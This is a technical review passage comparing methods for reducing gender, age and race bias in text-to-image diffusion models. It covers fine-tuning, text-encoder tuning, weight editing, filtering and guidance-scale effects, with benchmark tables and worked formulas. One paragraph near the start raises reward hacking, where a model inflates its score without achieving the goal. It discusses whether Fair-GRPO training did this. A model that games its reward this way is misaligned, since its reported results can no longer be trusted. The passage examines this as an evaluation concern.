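Chen and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using six Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. They measured fairness with a score from 0 to 1 that rises with variety in gender, age and race, and that combines the result for neutral prompts with a near-worst result from nine descriptions such as "a poor person". The score rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on this model and from 0.66 to 0.79 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID improved for both models.

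The averages hide some setbacks. For the newer model, the published gender scores correspond to these shares for the less common gender:

| Description | Original model | After Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| Intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| Poor | 15% | 27% |
| Gentle | 28% | 37% |
| Professional | 27% | 21% |
| Successful | 8% | 5.5% |

The model became less balanced for "professional" and "successful", two descriptions where stereotypes seem especially harmful. Chen and colleagues tested the model on prompts that were not used in training, and the correction carried over unevenly to the new wording. Rewarding each attribute separately also leaves combinations uncontrolled. The reward would not penalise a set in which all the elderly people were men, as long as age and gender were each balanced overall.

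Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score should measure. Chen and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because their fairness score rose along with the reward during training. But the same classifiers produced both scores, so faces they mislabeled in the model's favor would have raised both. Shen and colleagues used a better safeguard by training separate classifiers for testing. They still had to look at the images to find the faces with misleading labels.

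### Correcting how the model encodes a prompt

*LightFair* reduces the cost of fine-tuning by avoiding the long chain of denoising steps. It generates images of male and female doctors, for example, and averages the CLIP embeddings of each group into a centre. It then tunes the text encoder until the embedding of "doctor" is equally far from both centres. For k groups at distances dᵢ, with an average distance d̄, the main loss is their standard deviation:

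ℓ = √( (1/k) · Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² )

If "doctor" is 0.60 from the male centre and 0.70 from the female centre, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero when the distances are equal. Of two further terms, one encourages equal quality between groups and the other keeps the embedding close to the images' overall centre. If the second of these is too weak, image quality drops.

*LightFair* trains only the text encoder's LoRA, because generating the images requires no gradients, and its experiments ran on an RTX 4090. The abstract reports a quarter of the training burden of another method, but doesn't name that method.

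On six occupations, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way reduced the gender score from 0.73 to 0.30, or from about 86:14 to 65:35. The race score, which has a maximum of 0.67 for the three groups tested, fell from 0.54 to 0.18. *LightFair* includes a proof that equal distances produce equal numbers of images, but the proof assumes that a group's probability depends only on its distance from the prompt, following a bell-shaped curve. The real generator may not follow that rule, and the noise-predicting network tends to amplify the imbalance it receives. The remaining 65:35 split suggests that aiming for equal distances helps but doesn't guarantee equal numbers.

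To protect image quality, *LightFair* uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the tuned one after that. The reasoning is that the main subject takes shape first and details such as gender appear later. In tests, using the tuned encoder too early added stray objects. Switching much later left the bias almost unchanged because the attributes had already formed, which suggests that gender is determined fairly early, even though it may become visible late.

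Fair Mapping does not change the text encoder. It adds a linear layer between the encoder and the image generator, and a detector determines whether each prompt needs that layer. *LightFair* rebuilt the method from its published description and reported that the gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.46 and the race score from 0.54 to 0.34. With the gender correction, a score for visual appeal also fell, from 4.78 to 4.34.

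The layer is so simple that one could build it into the generator's weights. If M is the layer's matrix, e the embedding and W a cross-attention matrix, then

W(Me) = (WM)e

Replacing W with WM would therefore produce the same images as keeping the layer separate, even though the first counts as in-training debiasing and the second as post-hoc. The separate layer's one advantage is that the detector can switch it off when a prompt already asks for a male nurse.

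### Calculating new weights directly

Unified Concept Editing finds new values for the same cross-attention matrices by calculating the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the words to change, where cᵢ is a word's embedding and vᵢ the output it should produce. For debiasing, vᵢ is the old output shifted towards the under-represented groups. The second sum covers words that should keep their old output. Because both sums contain only squares, the best matrix has an exact formula:

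W = (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W_old·cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A toy example shows how such an edit can spread. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the output is a single number, positive for male and negative for female. The old matrix is (2, −1). The word "doctor", at (1, 0), should move from 2 to 0, while "hospital", at (0.6, 0.8), should stay at 0.4. The only matrix that does both is (0, 0.5). The effect on two words that nobody listed is very different:

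| Word | Embedding | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (to change) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital (to keep) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lawyer (not listed) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Nurse (not listed) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |

The edit generalises usefully to "lawyer", which becomes more neutral because its embedding is similar to that of "doctor". However, it overcorrects "nurse", which changes from female to male. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes it much easier to change one word without affecting others, but the risk remains for words in neither list.

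A direct edit takes effect wherever the listed words appear, without a program to recognise them in each prompt. But it controls the output of a matrix rather than the proportions in the finished images. When Shen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 37 occupations and tested it on their set of 50, the gender score fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. In *LightFair*'s test on six occupations, the race score fell from 0.54 to 0.44, but the gender score rose from 0.73 to 0.78.

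## Which approach does better in side-by-side image tests?

In direct comparisons of image generators, fine-tuning and the best post-hoc methods do about equally well on gender. The results for race are mixed, and those for age are hard to interpret. Results also depend on who ran the test, because papers that introduce a method usually report that it outperforms the others. *FairGen* (2024), for example, reports beating earlier methods "by a large margin". Several methods did well in the papers that introduced them but badly in a competitor's paper.

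### Four occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The most useful comparison follows a procedure from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced DiffLens. For each method, Stable Diffusion generates 500 faces each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The first two occupations usually produce men and the other two usually produce women. FairFace, a public classifier, then estimates the probability that each face belongs to each of two genders, three age groups and four races.

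The table compares the average probabilities with an equal split and gives the mean FD over the four occupations. FID compares all 2,000 images with FFHQ, a collection of real face photographs. *Debias Anything* later added its own results and those of ICM, a 2026 method that uses labelled examples to find where a model determines an attribute. Latent editing and latent direction both add learned vectors at the network's bottleneck.

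| Method | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD | Gender FID | Age FID | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 | 120.1 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 | 161.5 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 | 99.2 | 119.9 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 | 114.9 | 116.9 |
| Latent direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 | 113.8 | 128.3 |
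| Latent editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.1 | 200.9 | 153.1 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 | 147.7 | 126.9 |
| *Debias Anything* | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 113.8 | 110.6 | 114.7 |

For gender, an FD of 0.564 is equivalent to a 90:10 split, 0.200 to 64:36, and 0.050 to 54:46. For age and race, the shares also depend on the relative sizes of the smaller groups. If those groups are equal in size, an age FD of 0.752 means about 95% of people are in the largest group, 0.206 means 50%, and 0.049 means 37%. A race FD of 0.558 means 73% are in the largest group, 0.401 means 60%, and 0.198 means 42%.

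DiffLens and the fine-tuned model are effectively tied on gender. The gap is equivalent to a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the share of women, and chance alone typically moves that share by about 2 points in a set of 500 images. Latent direction, *Debias Anything* and fine-tuning perform similarly on race, and all three do much better than DiffLens. In its appendix, *Debias Anything* describes its race score as the lowest in the table, but latent direction's is lower.

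The averages also combine very different results across occupations. For doctors and firefighters alone, the average gender FD of *Debias Anything* would be about 0.06, close to the overall scores of DiffLens and fine-tuning. Its weaker overall score comes from the images of nurses and receptionists, which still showed women more than 70% of the time.

### Problems with the age column

The fine-tuned model tested in the DiffLens paper was probably never trained to change age, which may explain why it appears to fail completely on age. The paper instead concludes that fine-tuning "struggles with age bias mitigation". The model's FID and its two CLIP scores (similarity to the prompt and to the original images) are identical in the gender, age and race columns, so the same set of images was evidently used for all three. The paper describes the model only as "released", without specifying which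 one it is.

Shen and colleagues, who developed the fine-tuning method, released six versions. Only one was trained on age, and its target was 75% young and 25% old people rather than equal thirds. If that version had met its target exactly, and FairFace had put its young people in the middle group and its old people in the oldest, it would have scored about 0.54. The measured score of 0.746 is almost the same as the original model's, which suggests that the version tested was trained only on gender and race. The age column therefore can't show whether fine-tuning works for age. In their own test, Shen and colleagues came very close to their target of 25% old people.

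The age target is also strange, because FairFace's groups are 0–19, 20–59 and 60 or over, and a perfect score requires a third of the doctors and firefighters to look younger than 20. DiffLens's FD of 0.049 implies that the classifier gave these faces, on average, at least a 29% probability of being under 20. *Debias Anything* notes a related problem with its own result: its guidance aims for "a young person", who will often look about 25 and so falls in FairFace's middle group.

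How DiffLens reached its age score of 0.049 is also unclear. The settings in its appendix amplify the features for old people in a third of the batches and leave the other batches unchanged. Since about 95% of the original faces fall in one age group, at least 63% of all faces would remain there with these settings, and the FD could not fall below about 0.36. The reported score presumably comes from settings that the appendix doesn't list.

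### Who ran the baselines

DiffLens's developers ran the other methods in the original comparison. *Debias Anything* copied those results and reran only the uncorrected model. The rerun's FDs were within 0.005 of the published ones, which supports the measurement but doesn't show how well the competing methods were tuned. Its FID was 117.1, compared with the published 120.1, so FID differences of a few points mean little. *Debias Anything* also used only one random seed, and its adapter had trained on images of the same four occupations.

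The fine-tuned model faced two disadvantages. Judging by its scores, it was correcting gender and race together, while the other methods corrected one attribute at a time. It also had a different racial target. Shen and colleagues combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group and aimed for that group to make up a quarter of images, but the DiffLens procedure counts White, Black, Asian and Indian faces and doesn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If the model had met its own target exactly and half of the combined group had looked Middle Eastern or Latino, only 12.5% of faces would have counted as White, giving an FD of 0.125.

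Shen and colleagues used the FairFace dataset to train some of the classifiers that guided their fine-tuning. A FairFace classifier may therefore score the results too favourably.

### Rankings that reverse

*LightFair*, which tunes the text encoder, provides another comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses the prompt "Photo portrait of a/an [occupation], a person", generates 100 images per occupation and repeats the evaluation five times. Its bias score measures differences between the groups' shares, so 0 is perfect balance. The results for race are:

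| Method | Race bias | FID | Visual appeal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 275.1 | 4.78 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.50 | 262.7 | 4.55 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.44 | 281.2 | 4.76 |
| Fair Mapping | 0.34 | 281.0 | 4.53 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.34 | 271.9 | 4.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.20 | 270.1 | 4.33 |
| *LightFair* | 0.18 | 260.0 | 4.80 |

Two methods that change the model's weights have the best scores in this table, but their scores differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. On gender, *LightFair* scored 0.30 and *Balancing Act* scored 0.41.

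Both comparisons found that fine-tuning greatly reduced racial bias. Their results differ for *Balancing Act*, which steers a batch towards the target. It reduced the race score by less than 3% in the DiffLens comparison but by 37% in *LightFair*'s. The two tests used different prompts and racial groups, with three groups in *LightFair* and four in the DiffLens comparison. DiffLens's developers also took only the gender classifier from the original project, so they had to train the other classifiers that *Balancing Act* needs.

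Results for image quality also differ between the tests. In the DiffLens comparison, *Balancing Act* worsened the gender FID from 120 to 152, and fine-tuning worsened it to 161. In *LightFair*'s gender test, *Balancing Act* scored 272 and fine-tuning 278, compared with 275 for the original model, and these differences were within the variation between repeats. *LightFair* found a clear drop in visual appeal after fine-tuning, though.

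Fair Diffusion, which pushes each image in a randomly chosen direction, brought typical occupations close to an even gender split in its developers' test. In *LightFair*'s test, the gender score rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.79. *LightFair* suggests that overcorrection may explain such results. A weak push seems a more likely cause, since a strong push in random directions should have brought the split closer to even.

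The largest reversal involves debiasVL, which projects bias out of the text embeddings. When Shen and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender bias score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, equivalent to a gender split going from 83:17 to 99:1. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, *LightFair* found that debiasVL cut the score from 0.85 to 0.43. The two models use different text encoders, which may explain the opposite results.

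The ranking of methods can change with the generator, even within one paper. On a face generator that takes no prompts, latent editing reduced the race FD to 0.317, compared with 0.447 for DiffLens. On Stable Diffusion, latent editing did worse than DiffLens on every attribute.

Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for fairness. On prompts in the same format as the training prompts, the model fine-tuned for gender and race had a gender score of 0.16 (lower is better), compared with 0.55 for the fairness prompt. On 40 captions from a web dataset, fine-tuning still did better, but the gap was about half as large, with scores of 0.32 and 0.51.

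### Prompts that beat internal edits

Fu and colleagues compared FairImagen, their edit to prompt embeddings, with other methods on Stable Diffusion 3. They generated 12 images for each of 100 professions and used a different classifier, DeepFace. On their fairness scale, 1 is perfect balance. The last two columns come from the gender test:

| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Image quality | Match with prompt |
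|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| General request to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.601 | 0.755 |
| Group named in each prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.586 | 0.766 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.528 | 0.769 |
| Latent direction | 0.507 | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.776 |
| Swapping gendered or racial words | 0.547 | 0.358 | 0.549 | 0.772 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.541 | 0.771 |

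Naming a group in each prompt gave fairer results than any of the other methods, and better image quality than FairImagen. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because people had to write the prompts. But FairT2I uses a language model to write them, which seriously weakens the case for more complicated edits.

The scores probably understate how balanced the images were. The hand-written prompts named men and women equally often, so the gender score would have been 1 if the generator had followed every prompt and DeepFace had labelled every face correctly. The actual score was 0.732, equivalent to a 63:37 split, so either the generator failed to follow many of the prompts or DeepFace mislabelled many of the faces. If DeepFace had labelled about a quarter of the women as men and made no other errors, the score would have been about the same. Small samples lower the scores further. If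 the score is calculated separately for each profession, a generator that produces men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.77 with 12 images.

ITI-GEN achieved nearly perfect balance on some attributes in its original tests but did worse here than a general request to avoid bias. The version Fu and colleagues describe adds image embeddings to the prompt's embedding, whereas the original learns new tokens and draws equally from each category. The name "latent direction" also covers two methods. DiffLens's developers applied one at the bottleneck of the image network, while Fu and colleagues applied the other to the prompt embedding.

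### When the benchmark has a different target

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BIGbench*, tested eight generators and three debiasing methods with a set of 47,040 prompts covering occupations, personal characteristics and social relationships. When a prompt doesn't specify an attribute, *BIGbench* compares the generated shares p with real-world shares q:

score = ½ · (1 + Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²))

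The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares, and a higher score means less bias. The real-world shares come mostly from global population data, but those for gender and age within occupations come from US employment figures.

This score can rise with the imbalance that most debiasing methods try to remove. If women make up 90% of the people in an occupation, a generator that draws only women scores 0.997, while one that draws equal numbers of women and men scores 0.89. A method that came first in the DiffLens comparison could therefore lower a generator's *BIGbench* score by removing that imbalance. The scale is also narrow because shares can't be negative. Even a generator that drew only men would score 0.56.

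Test results depend as much on the classifier used to label the images as on the target. Luo and colleagues compared several classifiers with human labels on 1,000 generated images. CLIP, which some fairness studies use for labelling, was right about sex 87.2% of the time, race 71.4% and age 37.9%. A model they had fine-tuned for the task scored 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%. If CLIP's errors were equally common for men and women, a true 90:10 split would appear as about 80:20.

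*Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) instead reports Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and chi-squared distance for faces generated without prompts. All three are reasonable ways to compare distributions, but readers can't convert an average of one into an average of another without the underlying shares.

### Few tests on current generators

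Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and uses a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and expands it again. DiffLens and *Balancing Act* act on the U-Net's bottleneck, but many newer generators use transformers, which have no such bottleneck. The DiffLens paper leaves transformers to future work. *Debias Anything* proposes using an intermediate transformer layer instead, but all three generators it tested were U-Nets. *LightFair* reports that its method also works on a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion.

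Few studies compare the two approaches directly on newer models. Fu and colleagues used a generator from 2024 but didn't include *LightFair* or Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model in their comparison. Jiang and colleagues tested headshots from more recent generators, including Flux-2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, but compared only prompts and filters. None of these studies compares fine-tuning with a post-hoc method on a generator from 2025 or 2026. The tie on gender may not hold for current systems, some of which produce nearly equal numbers of men and women overall before any correction.

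### Does fairness cost image quality?

Fairer methods don't consistently produce worse images. In the main comparison, DiffLens had the best scores for both gender balance and gender FID, while latent editing did badly on both. *LightFair* also improved both FID and balance. However, DiffLens's age edit may have lowered FID from 120.1 to 99.2 only because the reference photographs show a wider range of ages than the original images.

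The evidence on whether fine-tuning harms quality is contradictory, even within the DiffLens paper. The fine-tuned model has one of the worst FIDs, but on gender its images are the most similar to the originals (CLIP similarity of 0.878, versus 0.850 for DiffLens), partly because Shen and colleagues' training rewards that similarity. The paper also describes the fine-tuned model's sample images of firefighters as high in quality but poorly balanced, the opposite of what its gender scores suggest.

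Similarity scores also favour methods that barely change the image, since an unchanged image is a perfect match. On race, DiffLens had a high similarity score of 0.910, but its FD was still 0.401. These multi-method tables don't compare methods at the same level of balance, which a fair test of quality would do.

The trade-off is clearer when researchers vary the strength of a single method. Fu and colleagues found that removing more of the prompt embedding improved fairness but reduced image quality and the match with the prompt. In *Debias Anything*'s tests on a small face generator, FID barely changed, from 6.31 to 6.25, when the gender split moved from 57:43 to 52:48. Stronger debiasing brought the split to within a percentage point of even, with an FID of 6.44. Reducing the imbalance to below 0.1 points raised FID to 7.69.

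## Which fairness guarantees hold, and where do they fail?

Test scores measure how a method performed on specific prompts and settings, as judged by a specific classifier. A few methods also have a mathematical proof, but it often guarantees something narrower than the fairness a user has in mind.

| Kind of guarantee | What it covers | What it requires | Methods that offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
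| Theorem about labels | The labels on the returned outputs | A model that sometimes produces every group | Coupon collector; rejection sampling with known rates |
| Theorem about an idealised sampler | The outputs of a sampler that meets the proof's assumptions | Exact scores, bell-shaped distributions or similar simplifications | Attribute switching; Score Guidance; *LightFair* |
| Measured average | The outputs of one test | Later use that resembles the test | Prompt rewriting; internal edits; most steering; most fine-tuning |

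The theorem about labels is the most useful in practice. Jiang and colleagues proved that their coupon collector matches any target the model can supply, whatever the model's own rates, so the guarantee still holds after a provider updates the model. However, the number of calls it needs is unpredictable.

Theorems about idealised samplers are less directly related to the images users see. Choi and colleagues proved that, with attribute switching, the finished image doesn't depend on the attribute value chosen at the start, but this doesn't determine what share of the images show women. A lemma in *Debias Anything* approximates the chance that a noisy image will end up with an attribute. It assumes that a finished image has the attribute with a probability proportional to e^(w·S), where S is a similarity score between −1 and 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the chance for a noisy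 image is then w times the average score of the images it could become, plus an error between 0 and w²/2. The error is tiny when w is small but can be large when w is large, and the lemma doesn't determine any group's share of the outputs.

Naming a randomly drawn group in each prompt gives a guarantee that is only partly theoretical, because the bound on its error depends on how often the generator ignores the named group, and that rate has to be measured.

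No method that changes the model's weights has a proven guarantee about labels. A user can still get one by running the coupon collector on a fine-tuned model, which usually takes fewer calls than running it on the original model.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a model generates 10,000 images and 5% of them show women. An attribute classifier labels 95% of the women correctly, but it also labels 10% of the men as women:

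| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 475 | 950 | 1,425 |
| Labelled as men | 25 | 8,550 | 8,575 |

Only a third of the images labelled as women show women, and 0.3% of those labelled as men do. If a filter takes half its images from each label, the labels are split exactly 50:50 and the theorem holds, but women make up only about 17% of the result (half of 33.3% plus half of 0.3%).

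The errors have such a large effect because the generator draws far more men than women. If it drew both equally often, the same classifier and filter would return 48% women. Improving the balance with prompts or fine-tuning before filtering therefore helps.

Jiang and colleagues suggest correcting for known label errors by adjusting the label shares the program aims for. Let C be a matrix that gives, for each label, the probability that an output with that label belongs to each group. Label shares u then produce true shares Cu, and the program chooses the u that brings Cu closest to the target. In the example, reaching 30% women would require 90% of the batch's labels to be "woman". A target of 50% is out of reach, because even a batch labelled entirely "woman" would contain only 33% women. The correction also requires estimates of how often the model produces each group, because C depends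 on those rates. Not needing these estimates is one of the coupon collector's main advantages.

Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), which Teo and colleagues developed, corrects the measurement and leaves the images alone. If p is the true share of women, and the classifier is right about a fraction a of women and b of men, the share it reports will on average be

p̂ = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

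Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (p̂ − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, the classifier reports 14.25% women, and the formula recovers (0.1425 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 5%.

Teo and colleagues tested CLEAM on hand-labelled images, about 9,000 from each of two GANs and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. One GAN's faces were 64.2% female. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated 61.0%, and CLEAM corrected this to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with 86% accuracy, estimated 53.2%, which would make a clearly unbalanced generator look nearly fair. CLEAM corrected that estimate to 63.6%.

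For gender, the smallest GAN error was about 5% of the true share. Teo and colleagues point out that some published fairness gains are smaller than that, including gains of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. This calls for caution, but the rankings may still be right. If the classifier makes the same errors on two generators, the formula implies that it shrinks the measured difference between them without reversing it. Classifier errors are a bigger problem for claims that a generator has reached balance.

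CLEAM also relies on error rates that apply to the images being measured, and a filter that selects images by label changes those rates. In the filtered batch above, the classifier has labelled about 40% of the men as women, because the filter favoured men with that wrong label. With the original rates, CLEAM would estimate the share of women at 47%, when the true share is 17%. An auditor would need new labels from people or from a classifier that makes different mistakes.

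Classifier errors distort the result less with training than with filtering, provided the error rates stay the same. If fine-tuning changes a generator until the classifier labels half its images as women, 47% of the people really are women. But training may change the error rates. A filter only selects from images the generator already produces, while training can push the generator towards faces that the classifier mislabels, as happened when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the noise-predicting network.

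### When the settings change

A measured average may no longer hold when the user changes a detail that seems unimportant, such as the wording of a prompt. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labeled Stable Diffusion images, women appeared in 18.6% of those for "a photo with the face of an individual" and 54.8% of those for "a photo with the face of a person".

The guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt controls the image, is another such setting. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split a group's total bias at scale w into two parts:

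Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Here T is the group's target share, Q_w is its share of the outputs at guidance scale w, and Q_ref is its share at a reference scale, such as the one a developer used for debiasing. The last bracket is the model bias, and the other is the guidance bias. If the target is 50% women and a model produces 45% at the reference scale and 30% at a higher one, the model bias is −5 points and the guidance bias is −15 points.

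Guidance aims to sample from p(x) · f(x)^w, where the guidance function f is larger for images that fit the prompt better. The ratio of men to women therefore becomes

(ratio at w) = (ratio without guidance) · E[f^w | men] / E[f^w | women]

E is the average over a group's images. Suppose the unguided model produces equal numbers of men and women, and f is 0.9 for every man and 0.6 for every woman. At w = 1, the ratio of men to women is 0.9 to 0.6, or 60:40. At w = 5, it is 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 88:12.

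By the theorem, the ratio stays the same at every scale if f has the same distribution in both groups. Equal averages don't guarantee this. For example, if f is 0.6 for every man, but 0.9 for half the women and 0.3 for the other half, both groups average 0.6 and the split is even at w = 1. At w = 5, 79% of the images show women, because raising f to a high power gives disproportionate weight to the best-fitting images.

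This result concerns the distribution that guidance is meant to produce, which a real sampler doesn't reproduce exactly. Another theorem covers the sampler's output, but only for bell-shaped data and a guidance function with a particular exponential form. For real networks, Kim and colleagues treat the condition as approximate. Under the theorem, guidance also preserves the model's original ratio, even if that ratio is biased.

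StayFair has a version for each kind of guidance. When a separate classifier guides the sampler, StayFair trains that classifier to give both groups the same distribution of scores. In ordinary text-to-image guidance, the sampler subtracts a prediction made with an empty prompt, so StayFair shifts the empty prompt's embedding towards one gender. Shifting it towards "male" makes the final images more female. The generator stays frozen, but finding the right shift for each prompt requires generating images at low and high guidance scales.

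A toy experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model on coloured digits, with digits standing for occupations and red or green for gender. They then guided the same model with two classifiers that had learned opposite links between digit and colour. The colours drifted in opposite directions with the two classifiers, so the drift came from the guidance function.

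The main tests covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales. For each occupation, the drift is the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the scales:

| Model | Average drift, ordinary guidance | Average drift, StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, uncorrected | 15.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | 19.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Unified Concept Editing | 13.2 points | 7.6 points |

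Shen and colleagues released the fine-tuned model. Its average distance from an even split was 13.7 points at the scale used for debiasing and 14.1 over all five scales, so an average over occupations would have hidden most of the drift. Some of the drift is due to chance, since each share comes from about 100 images per run. StayFair hardly changed the fine-tuned model's average distance (13.8 points), but it reduced the distance at the worst scale by 3.1 points. Even with StayFair, FLUX.2's average distance at the worst scale was 36 points, equivalent to an 86:14 split.

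Training across a range of scales helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with randomly chosen scales, the drift fell from 19.3 to 12.0 points, but the average distance from an even split rose to 16.5. The same change did not help Unified Concept Editing. StayFair had an advantage in this comparison because it searched for a separate shift for each occupation in the test. A quicker version, which estimates the shift for a new prompt from ten images, reduced the drift on Stable Diffusion 3 only from 9.9 to 8.6 points.

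Steering and embedding edits also drift as the guidance scale changes. Fair Diffusion's random push weakened at high scales, where the prompt's guidance overwhelmed it. An edit that alternates between an altered and an unaltered prompt failed at low scales, because it works through the guidance. Across all five scales, Fair Diffusion was still only 5.4 points from its target on average, much closer than the fine-tuned model. In *LightFair*'s test, however, Fair Diffusion made the gender balance slightly worse, so its performance seems to depend heavily on how testers set it up.

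Training may even cause this kind of drift. In FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the majority gender in 96% of tests on occupations that are mostly male in the US workforce, but in only 40% of tests on mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's prediction for an empty prompt, which appears to lean female in both FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. Guidance subtracts that prediction, which pushes images towards men, so an occupation that starts evenly balanced will tend to become more male as the guidance scale rises. They suggest that the lean may be a by-product of the developers' attempts to rebalance the models, but neither company has published its training data or methods.

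Filtering copes best with changed settings because the coupon collector selects from whatever the model produces. When the starting balance is worse, the labels still match the target proportions, but filtering needs more calls to the model and labeling errors do more harm.

### Equal numbers, unequal quality

A generator can draw the right number of women and draw them badly. Vérine and colleagues, whose work appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, proved that correct proportions place almost no limit on this. Let P be the real data and Q the generator's output, and let D measure the distance between them in a way that reflects quality and variety. If group a makes up a share πₐ of both, then

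D(P‖Q) = Σ πₐ · D(Pₐ‖Qₐ)

The total distance is a weighted average over the groups. In the paper's example of two equally sized groups, a total of 1 could mean a distance of 1 for each, or 0.02 for one and 1.98 for the other. The theorem shows more generally that, for almost any total distance and any gap smaller than that total, some generator produces the groups in exactly the right proportions but has a distance for one group that exceeds every other group's by at least that gap. Small groups are at particular risk because they have little weight in the average. If a group makes up 10% of the data, increasing its distance by 1 raises the total by only 0.1.

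The theorem shows that such generators can exist, but not how common they are. But the tests on faces and biographies did find gaps in quality after filtering. Across all the experiments, the accuracy of the proportions had almost no correlation with the gaps in quality.

Vérine and colleagues propose a stricter standard, equalized generative treatment, under which the distances for any two groups may differ by at most a small amount δ. To approach it, they fine-tune the model on

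min over Q of max over a of D(Pₐ‖Qₐ)

Vérine and colleagues focus each stage of training on the group for which the model currently performs worst. For diffusion models, they choose this group separately at each noise level, because the hardest group can differ between levels. They also track a running average of each group's loss so that the choice doesn't depend on one unusual batch.

On one face generator, this reduced the gap between men and women from 2.0 to 0.1 percentage points for precision (realism) and from 4.2 to 0.2 for recall (variety). Giving under-represented groups more weight reduced the recall gap only to 2.3 points. Training the generator to take gender as an input widened the recall gap to 6.8 points, although it nearly eliminated the gap in training loss.

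The method equalized recall between the groups by lowering it for both. Recall for the better-served group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%. The published gaps imply that recall for the other group also fell, from 87.5% to between 86.4% and 86.8%.

Language models improved less. For the Llama model with the widest gaps, the difference in precision between biographies of women and men fell from 25.4 to 22.3 points, and the difference in recall from 15.1 to 12.9.

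Training has the clearest advantage on this failure. The coupon collector does not correct any deficiencies in a group's outputs. A filter could also select for quality, but it couldn't add variety that the model lacks.

### When other words carry gender

Most tests use short prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, AAAI 2026) examines prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat", in which the clothing has gender associations of its own. In CLIP's embeddings, "pink" is close to images of women, and "hat" is fairly close to images of men.

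The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 36 occupations, with 200 images for each prompt. The fairness discrepancy (FD) here appears to be the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0 means an even split and 1 means all images show one gender. The match score measures how well the image fits the prompt.

| Method | FD, plain prompt | FD, with clothing or object | Match, plain prompt | Match, with clothing or object |
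|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Latent direction | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Context bias control | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail on the longer prompts, but the averages only weakly support this, because latent direction and *Balancing Act* did almost as badly on the short, plain ones. FairQueue, which refines the use of learned prompt tokens, balanced the genders for both kinds of prompt, and its images matched the longer prompts better than the short ones.

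Results for individual occupations provide better evidence. For CEOs, *Balancing Act* reached an FD of 0.04 with a plain prompt (a gender split of about 52:48), but 0.61 when the prompt added clothing or objects (about 80:20). For mechanics, the FD of latent direction rose from 0.09 to 0.42. Additions can also reduce a bias. Adding a briefcase to the prompt made the generated secretaries less uniformly female, and the uncorrected model's FD for nurses fell from 0.97 to 0.63 on the longer prompts.

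Li and colleagues' context bias control first removes the gender direction from the embeddings of selected words, much as EquiSteer removes it from a layer's output. At each denoising step, context bias control then estimates which gender the image leans towards and adds back some of the part associated with the other gender.

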